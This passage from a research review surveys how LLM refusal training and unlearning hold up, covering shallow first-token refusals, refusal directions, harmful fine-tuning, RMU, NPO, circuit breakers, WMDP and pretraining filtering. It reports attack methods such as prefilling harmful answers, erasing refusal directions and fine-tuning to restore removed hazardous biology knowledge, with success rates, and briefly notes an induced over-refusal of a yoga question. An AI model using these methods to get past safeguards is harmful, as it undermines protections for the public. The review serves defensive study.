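Qi and colleagues tested whether real chat models rely on this shortcut. They compared the probabilities that the base and chat versions gave to each token of harmful answers. The two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. This also showed in the models' behaviour. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% when given 40 tokens.

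Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, because people don't naturally start explaining how to make a bomb and then stop to apologise. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it only scores answers that the model itself writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the start of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalise what would come next.

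### Is there a single switch for refusal?

A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared this activity on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the space that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma replied that the information could be dangerous.

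But later work by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, so they overlapped only partly. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

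Joad and colleagues also strengthened each direction in turn. Whichever one they chose, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in much the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for more information. So the model's internal mechanism for refusing is more varied than Arditi and colleagues suggested, but one simple intervention can still control most of it.

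A model may recognise a request as harmful and comply anyway. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. Some prompts that get past safety training suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

### How quickly does further training weaken refusals?

Many people fine-tune a finished chat model for their own purposes, such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that this can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless and nobody intends it, though less than harmful data does. Qi and colleagues later measured both effects on two models. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that each model answered harmfully:

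| Further training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| A small set of harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |

Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed most refusals from both Llama-2 and Gemma. In one run on Llama-2, six parameter updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The effects of harmless data were much less predictable. Training on summarising conversations considerably weakened Llama-2's refusals but barely affected Gemma's, so a developer can't know whether a fine-tuned model is still safe without testing it again.

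The first few tokens are again part of the explanation. A chat model gives a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, so when such an answer appears in the training data, its first tokens have the highest loss and change the model the most. The model's safety mostly depends on those same tokens.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They propose that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity and compare to a spring. Their theory predicts that when a model is trained on a small amount of new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Olmo 3's pretraining data was about 130 times as large as its post-training data, so by this reasoning its fit to the post-training data would worsen roughly 130 times as fast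 as its fit to the pretraining data. The theory is quite idealised, since it treats all the data as if the model had learned it together and assumes a particular statistical distribution that Ji and colleagues did not test.

They also ran two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned base models in stages and saved a copy after each stage. They then trained the earlier copies on answers from the later ones, and the later copies on answers from the earlier ones. Training the later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as a sign that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could also just mean that the earlier copies write more predictable text.

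The second experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models given more safe training started out safer, but the unsafe training made them deteriorate faster before the decline levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so the effect isn't specific to safety. The effect was stronger in larger models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of a model pretrained on more data. Solaiman and Dennison also found that their 80 examples had the most effect on the largest model. Larger models may learn more from a few examples, whether those examples make them safer or less safe.

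If reversion gets stronger with model size and data, today's largest models could be especially prone to it. But Ji and colleagues did not test models that large, or follow a single model through all of pretraining and post-training.

### Can developers make refusals last longer?

If the trouble is that models never practise recovering from a bad start, developers can give them practice. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came at once, and in the rest it came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed these with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers, so that it would stay helpful. The attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell sharply:

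| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| A specially optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated attempts with different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The safety training made the model only slightly less helpful. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training. The new model also kept more of its refusals than the original did after harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke down its refusals, though in several cases less completely.

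The order of the training data can matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the data in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses successive tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged version also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer. The result suggests that standard DPO was still producing fairly shallow refusals two years after Qi and colleagues described the problem.

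Developers can also use a model's remaining ability to recognise harmful content after it has begun to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal activity at that marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and more so as the answers got longer. Activity at the answer's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. Whoever runs the model could check for the signal periodically and stop a harmful answer partway through, without retraining the model.

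Other methods target harmful knowledge, such as unlearning, or the internal activity that produces harmful outputs, such as circuit breaking. Some developers also try to teach safe behaviour during pretraining so that later fine-tuning changes it less.

Much of the evidence against refusal training comes from people with direct access to a model's parameters or internal activity, which an attacker needs to erase a refusal direction or strengthen a toxic key. Users of a closed model, which a company runs on its own computers, don't have this access. They can still write manipulative prompts, and some companies have let users supply the start of an answer, as Anthropic did for Claude in 2024.

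Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a closed model's parameters indirectly. Li and colleagues assume the attacker is such a customer, who can send prompts and training data but can't access the weights directly. The company still controls the training process, so it can screen the data, choose the objective and test the result.

Qi and colleagues modified the ordinary fine-tuning objective so that the pressure to change a token's probability fades as that probability moves away from the original model's. They limited changes strictly for the first five tokens of each answer and loosely for the rest, so the model could still learn a customer's task. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of instructions, compared with 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma to 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. Training Llama-2 to summarise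 conversations raised its rate to only 3.2%, compared with 23.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning with this objective only slightly reduces performance on the customer's task. Llama-2 learned to summarise conversations and write database queries almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy in school mathematics rose to 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's scores on all three tasks stayed within one point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. A company can require this objective for every customer who uses its service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can choose any objective.

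## Can harmful knowledge or behaviour be edited out of a finished model?

Developers can edit a finished model so that it does little better than chance on questions about dangerous biology but keeps most of its other abilities. However, the knowledge has usually come back after a small amount of further training, as do answers that a model was trained to refuse. Edits against toxic text and false statements have worked fairly well in small models. These edits are mostly meant to protect ordinary users, so it matters less whether an attacker could reverse them.

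### What would count as success?

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to make a virus more contagious. The papers on that subject are the forget set, and everything the model should still know is the retain set. Ideally, nobody could tell the edited model apart from one trained on the same data without those papers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this second model the retrained model.

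To check an edit against this standard, the developer would have to train the second model, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Comparing the two models' parameters would still be difficult, because training involves random choices and two runs on identical data produce different parameters. Comparing outputs isn't enough either. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can behave as if it had never seen the papers and still store their contents in its weights.

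Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine that it had been 1949 and that the training text had given that year instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation:

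I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights and U is the unlearning process. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, even someone who studied every weight would learn nothing about the year. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers test unlearning by trying to extract the fact.

Invented facts make it practical to compare a model meant to have forgotten something with one that never learned it. The TOFU dataset contains biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, try to make it forget some, and compare it with a copy fine-tuned only on the rest.

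### Training in reverse

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used it to stop models with up to 2.7 billion parameters from reciting particular passages. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model was no better at completing it than at completing text it had never seen. Forgetting a few passages did little damage to the model, but forgetting many at once damaged it substantially. Forgetting them in smaller groups, one after another, reduced the damage.

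Reversed training does this damage because its push on the model gets stronger as the model forgets. A model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step pushes the score of the token in the text by an amount proportional to 1 − P, where P is the token's probability. The push fades in ordinary training as P rises, but reversed training lowers P, and as P falls from 0.9 to 0.001, 1 − P grows from 0.1 to 0.999. The loss also has no upper limit, so reversed training has no natural stopping point. Since the same parameters also produce ordinary language, that soon deteriorates too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

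In an extreme case of an edit damaging a model, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 Large in reverse on toxic comments in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. None of its 1,000 test outputs counted as toxic, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than 10 billion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens to choose from, so the edited model predicted text far worse than random guessing would.

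Developers can limit the damage by training normally on the retain set at the same time, a combination known as gradient difference. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also changes the loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues started from the DPO loss and dropped the preferred answer, leaving only an answer to avoid:

loss = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + (p ÷ q)^β)

As in DPO, p and q are the text's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model. The push on the parameters is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

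weight = 2 × (p ÷ q)^β ÷ (1 + (p ÷ q)^β)

At the start p equals q, so the weight is 1. If β is 0.1 and each token in a 50-token passage has become about 2.7 times less probable, the logarithm of p ÷ q is −50 and the weight is only 0.013. Training therefore barely lowers the passage's probability further once it is very improbable, which makes the model less likely to collapse.

On TOFU, earlier methods struggled to make a model forget a tenth of the authors, while NPO combined with training on the retain set gave reasonable results for half of them. Broad subjects are harder to remove. When Łucki and colleagues used NPO alone to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, their models quickly broke down. Adding a retain loss prevented this, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, still fell from 58.1% to 52.1%.

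### What does the WMDP benchmark measure?

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing scores about 25%.

The questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions leave out the most dangerous information, because a public list of it would help attackers, and cover knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related. This knowledge is often dual-use, so a vaccine researcher might need it as much as an attacker.

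To check whether the public questions are a good stand-in for more sensitive ones, Li, Pan and colleagues tested models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored similarly on both sets, before and after unlearning.

Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can combine many facts into a working plan, so a high score doesn't mean that it could guide someone through making a weapon. A low score suggests that the model can't give much help, but it only shows what the model produces when asked in the ordinary way.

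### Disrupting the model's internal activity

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) was introduced together with WMDP. It trains a model so that hazardous text throws its internal activity into disorder. The loss has two terms:

loss = average of ‖activity on forget text − c × u‖² + α × average of ‖activity on retain text − original activity‖²

The activity is the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces for each token, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two such lists. The first term pulls the activity on hazardous text towards c × u, where u is a fixed random direction and c is a large number. The second term keeps the activity on other text close to its original values, and α sets the weight of this second term.

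For example, suppose the activity has only two numbers and starts at (1, 2) for every token, and c × u is (6, 8). A token of hazardous text then adds 5² + 6² = 61 to the loss, which training can reduce by moving the token's activity towards (6, 8). If this also moves the activity for a token of harmless text to (1.1, 2), the squared distance from its starting point is 0.01, which adds 1 to the loss when α is 100.

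After RMU training, the model writes gibberish when it processes hazardous content. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and that once one appears, the disruption affects every later token in the prompt.

Li, Pan and colleagues describe a version called CUT. CUT's direction comes from the difference between the model's activity when a prompt calls it a novice in a subject and its activity when a prompt calls it an expert. When they applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, the model's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

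The edit also damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects, which the average score does not show. The model kept its college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so training did little to preserve harmless virology. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that a company could serve the edited model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security professionals. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing the model's activity indiscriminately and proposes a more selective version.

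Circuit breaking applies a similar idea to harmful answers in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, record the original model's activity on harmful text and train the new model to produce activity at right angles to it:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity between new and original activity)

The rerouting loss is zero once the model's activity on harmful examples is at right angles to the original model's activity, so training doesn't push them further apart. A second term keeps activity on harmless conversations close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts until both terms count equally. If the model already refuses well, the developer removes the requests from the harmful examples and keeps only the answers, so that training changes the activity that produces harmful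 answers without changing the model's tendency to refuse.

Circuit breaking can stop an answer that has already begun, which ordinary refusal training does badly. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the start of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time. Circuit breaking cut this to 3.3%. Across ten tests, nine of them with some form of attack, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the quality of ordinary conversation hardly changed.

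One of those attacks adjusts the numbers that represent the words of a prompt instead of changing the words themselves. Zou and colleagues reported that it succeeded 9.6% of the time. Schwinn (2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to this kind of attack, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, so the result matters mainly for open-weight models.

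### Editing out toxicity and falsehoods

A developer can also remove a behaviour by first making it worse. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and recorded how much each parameter changed. They call this list of changes a task vector, and they subtracted it from the original model:

new parameters = original parameters − λ × (parameters after toxic training − original parameters)

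Toxicity can be reduced by training a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracting the resulting change in each parameter, multiplied by a scaling factor λ, from the original model. If toxic training raises a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 and λ is 1, the new value is 0.47. This edit reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the share only to 1.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

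Training on toxic text also changes parameters unrelated to toxicity, for instance by teaching the model to write in the style of online comments. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting the whole toxic vector could not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its other abilities. Its solution was to compare the toxic vector with seven others, from models trained on things like physics books and Roman novels, and subtract only the part unique to toxicity.

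Other methods change only the weights that seem responsible for a particular output. Developers mostly use them to correct facts, such as the name of the British prime minister after an election. One way to apply these methods to toxicity is to compare the model's activity on safe and unsafe answers to the same request, find the layer where the activity differs most, and alter only that layer. The toxic value vectors that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium would also be natural targets.

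Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, see two problems with using fact-editing methods to remove harmful behaviour. First, most of these methods make a corrected answer more probable without directly suppressing the old one. Second, a toxic reply has many acceptable replacements, so training the model towards a single correction is too restrictive.

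Targeted negative training starts from the model's own outputs, in which a person or a classifier has marked the unwanted words. Suppose that at some point in a reply the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2, "person" 0.5 and "friend" 0.3. The method sets the probability of "idiot" to zero and rescales the other two to add up to 1, which gives "person" 0.625 and "friend" 0.375. It then trains the model towards these new probabilities. Everywhere else, it trains the model towards its original probabilities, so that little else changes.

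Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi tested this on T5, a Google model with 220 million parameters that they had trained to reply to online comments. At first, 8.2% of its replies contained toxic words. The table compares one version of their method with unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of marked words without specifying which words should replace them:

| Method | Toxic replies | Similarity to original replies (BLEU, out of 100) | Stray "??" in the output |
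|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 1.7% | 37.1 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training | 1.0% | 60.2 | 3 |

The same classifier labelled the training examples and scored the results, so the model may have learned to avoid what the classifier detects rather than toxicity in general.

Hallucinations were harder to remove. It was difficult to eliminate more than about half of them from summaries written by a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2. The method can also make similar, unmarked words more common. In the example above, if "fool" had been an unmarked fourth option, it would have received part of the probability taken from "idiot".

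### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

Deeb and Roger designed a test using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of these facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Retraining couldn't restore the 157 facts if they had been removed from the model, but it might bring them back if the model had only learned not to state facts of this kind.

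They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the retain set. They measured the result like this:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This slightly exaggerates how much came back, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 70%, a model that guessed among four options would have a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the model had regained about 81% of the original model's accuracy above chance. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

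The results were different for facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35% with the other two methods. Those two methods may have removed the facts, since a model that had never seen the birthdays got at most 31.2% right after the same retraining. Tests based on invented facts, including TOFU, could therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

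This kind of test can show that knowledge has survived, but a negative result doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not uncover the rest.

Łucki and colleagues compared unlearning directly with refusal training. They used a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and trained two more versions themselves, one with NPO and one that learned through DPO to refuse questions about hazardous biology. They then tried several ways of getting the knowledge back. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions, and the edited models scored as follows:

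| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Erasing certain directions in the model's activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding optimised text to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

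Ten retain-set examples of harmless biology could hardly have taught the model the answers, and erasing directions or removing weights adds no information, so the knowledge must have been in the model all along. RMU was designed to remove that knowledge, but it was easier to reverse than refusal training in every row. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it damaged general ability more than RMU did.

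Earlier evidence had been more encouraging. Li, Pan and colleagues ran an automated search for text that would make an unlearned 34-billion-parameter model answer two hazardous questions. The search had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, but took fewer than 50 on the original model. However, this was a standard search. Łucki and colleagues used one adapted to how RMU works and recovered much of the knowledge from their smaller RMU model. An attack may therefore fail simply because nobody has adapted it to the defence.

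Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran a broader comparison. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested 65 resulting models against 11 attacks. Five of the attacks changed the prompt, and six changed the model's activity or weights. The table shows some of the methods, with biology scores from WMDP:

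| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activity or weights | Conversation score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 parameter updates and 128 examples, yet they raised the score of every still-usable model by more than 30 points. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples added more than 25 points. Most of the gain probably came from knowledge the models already had, because one update is very little training for learning a whole field. But the models could also have learned something new, since some of the examples were biology papers from the forget set.

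Circuit breaking did very well against prompt attacks but badly against changes to the weights, so it could be much more useful to a company that keeps its weights private than to one that publishes them. But prompt attacks may improve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models also test with fine-tuning, as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract.

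### Has unlearning become more durable?

TAR was designed to withstand further training, and only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so it is unclear how much of this resistance came from the safeguard and how much from general damage. Łucki and colleagues also note that TAR blocks some kinds of fine-tuning and has no effect on others. RepNoise is another method meant to resist retraining, but when Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, the treated model recovered as much accuracy as the original model reached with the same training.

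The credibility of durability claims therefore depends heavily on how hard testers tried to break the method. Retraining tests like the one in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* are convincing only if testers vary the training data and settings, and if the model is still useful.

Rathi and Radford (2026) reviewed the research on unlearning in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and concluded that current methods still fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They attribute this to the way models are organised, which doesn't let a developer remove one ability cleanly. In their experiments, filtering the pretraining data was about ten times as robust to such fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

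## What does leaving harmful text out of pretraining achieve?

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data can produce a model that does little better than chance on questions about that subject and keeps most of its other abilities. Anyone who has the weights can still teach the model the subject. This has usually taken more training than undoing an edit to a finished model, but the published attacks have been cheap, and those with a price estimate cost under $100 a run. A filtered model can also use dangerous text placed in its prompt.

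### Choosing what to remove

O'Brien and colleagues built the keyword list for their filter from 15,231 papers on worrying biology. Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from each paper, and the team kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses in their labelled collection were in such papers. The list includes names of obscure viruses, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The filter flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. In tests it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That figure fell to 44% when the test included ordinary web pages.

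ModernBERT, the small language model in the second stage, then gave each passage of a flagged document a score between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.01, so a single slightly suspicious passage was enough to remove a document. At this threshold the filter removed 5% of the midtraining documents, compared with 2% in another version with a threshold of 0.5.

The team trained models with two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 35 million pretraining documents (8.4%) and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, so it keeps more harmless science. The team repeated some documents to replace the removed text, so all the models trained on the same amount.

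A classifier that does well in tests can still be a poor filter for pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compares six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using its answers to WMDP questions as the harmful documents and its answers to ordinary science questions as the harmless ones.

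Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, classified these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A score of 1 means catching every harmful document and flagging no harmless ones. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model instead and also tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

Adding Sonnet made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small model alone lowered the score. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. Sonnet may also have had an advantage in the test because it had written the documents. Either way, a developer can't be sure that a filter works without training a model on the filtered data.

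### Documents or tokens?

Both teams removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their document classifier flagged 18% of their documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter also leaves many short medical passages behind.

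A model can learn from small amounts of text left in its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, but some of the pages quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French.

Token filtering needs a classifier that marks the relevant words in context. In the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter after lunch", it should mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter". Rathi and Radford then tried two treatments:

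- With loss masking, the model still sees the marked words as context, but training doesn't teach it to predict them.
- With removal, a placeholder replaces each marked token, so the model doesn't see the words at all.

Labels for individual tokens are hard to get. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. Running Gemma on all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the labels.

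They compared the two kinds of filter on models with 521 million parameters, removing 3% to 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the models consistently lost less knowledge of biology with token filtering.

### How much knowledge does filtering prevent?

O'Brien and colleagues had to correct the WMDP biology test before using it to measure their models' knowledge, because many of its questions could be answered correctly from the answer options alone. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. The team removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868.

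They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model doesn't see the options. The researchers measure how probable the model makes each of the four answers, adjusting for length, and count the most probable as its choice. This is called a cloze test. The table gives the results, along with an average score on four tests of general ability:

| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Questions that are harder to guess | Cloze test | General ability |
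|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions that are harder to guess, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may have kept this lead because some hazardous knowledge slipped through the filter, or because they could eliminate implausible options. The cloze result favours the second explanation, since the cloze test doesn't show the model any options to compare.

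The filtered models might also have scored badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on about 99,000 harmless questions. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

General ability hardly changed. The MMLU score was 44.9% without filtering, 44.8% with the weak filter and 43.2% with the strong filter. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, guessing the last word of a passage, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves models in general.

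The team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, so that hazardous text would disrupt its internal activity. Without any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the cloze test. Circuit breaking worked better when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers, but filtering worked better on average when the prompt included text optimised to draw out the knowledge. So filtering had no clear advantage against people who can only write prompts, and circuit breaking doesn't require training a new model.

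Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter achieved a 46% reduction on the full set of biology questions.

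Filtering caused no significant drop in Anthropic's tests of code, prose or general knowledge. Results in mathematics were noisier, with gains at some filtering thresholds and losses at others. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons, so the experiment provides better evidence about side effects than about how much dangerous knowledge a filter can prevent.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

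Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical papers. They expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model would need for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters (1.8 billion ÷ √30). A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The calculation uses the square root because larger models in this study also trained on proportionally more text, so computing grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters.

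The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. To get it, Rathi and Radford must have extrapolated the trend for unfiltered models to sizes well below the smallest model in the series, which had 61 million parameters.

The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filter. Larger unfiltered models learned more medicine, while filtered models of any size had little medical text to learn from. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They also gave poor answers to commonly searched questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

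When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. This worked well for large enough models, which could still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text, but it also reduced performance across the board.

The trend might not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter. Filtering would then become less effective above a certain model size, and their models are far too small to show where that might happen.

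### How much training brings the knowledge back?

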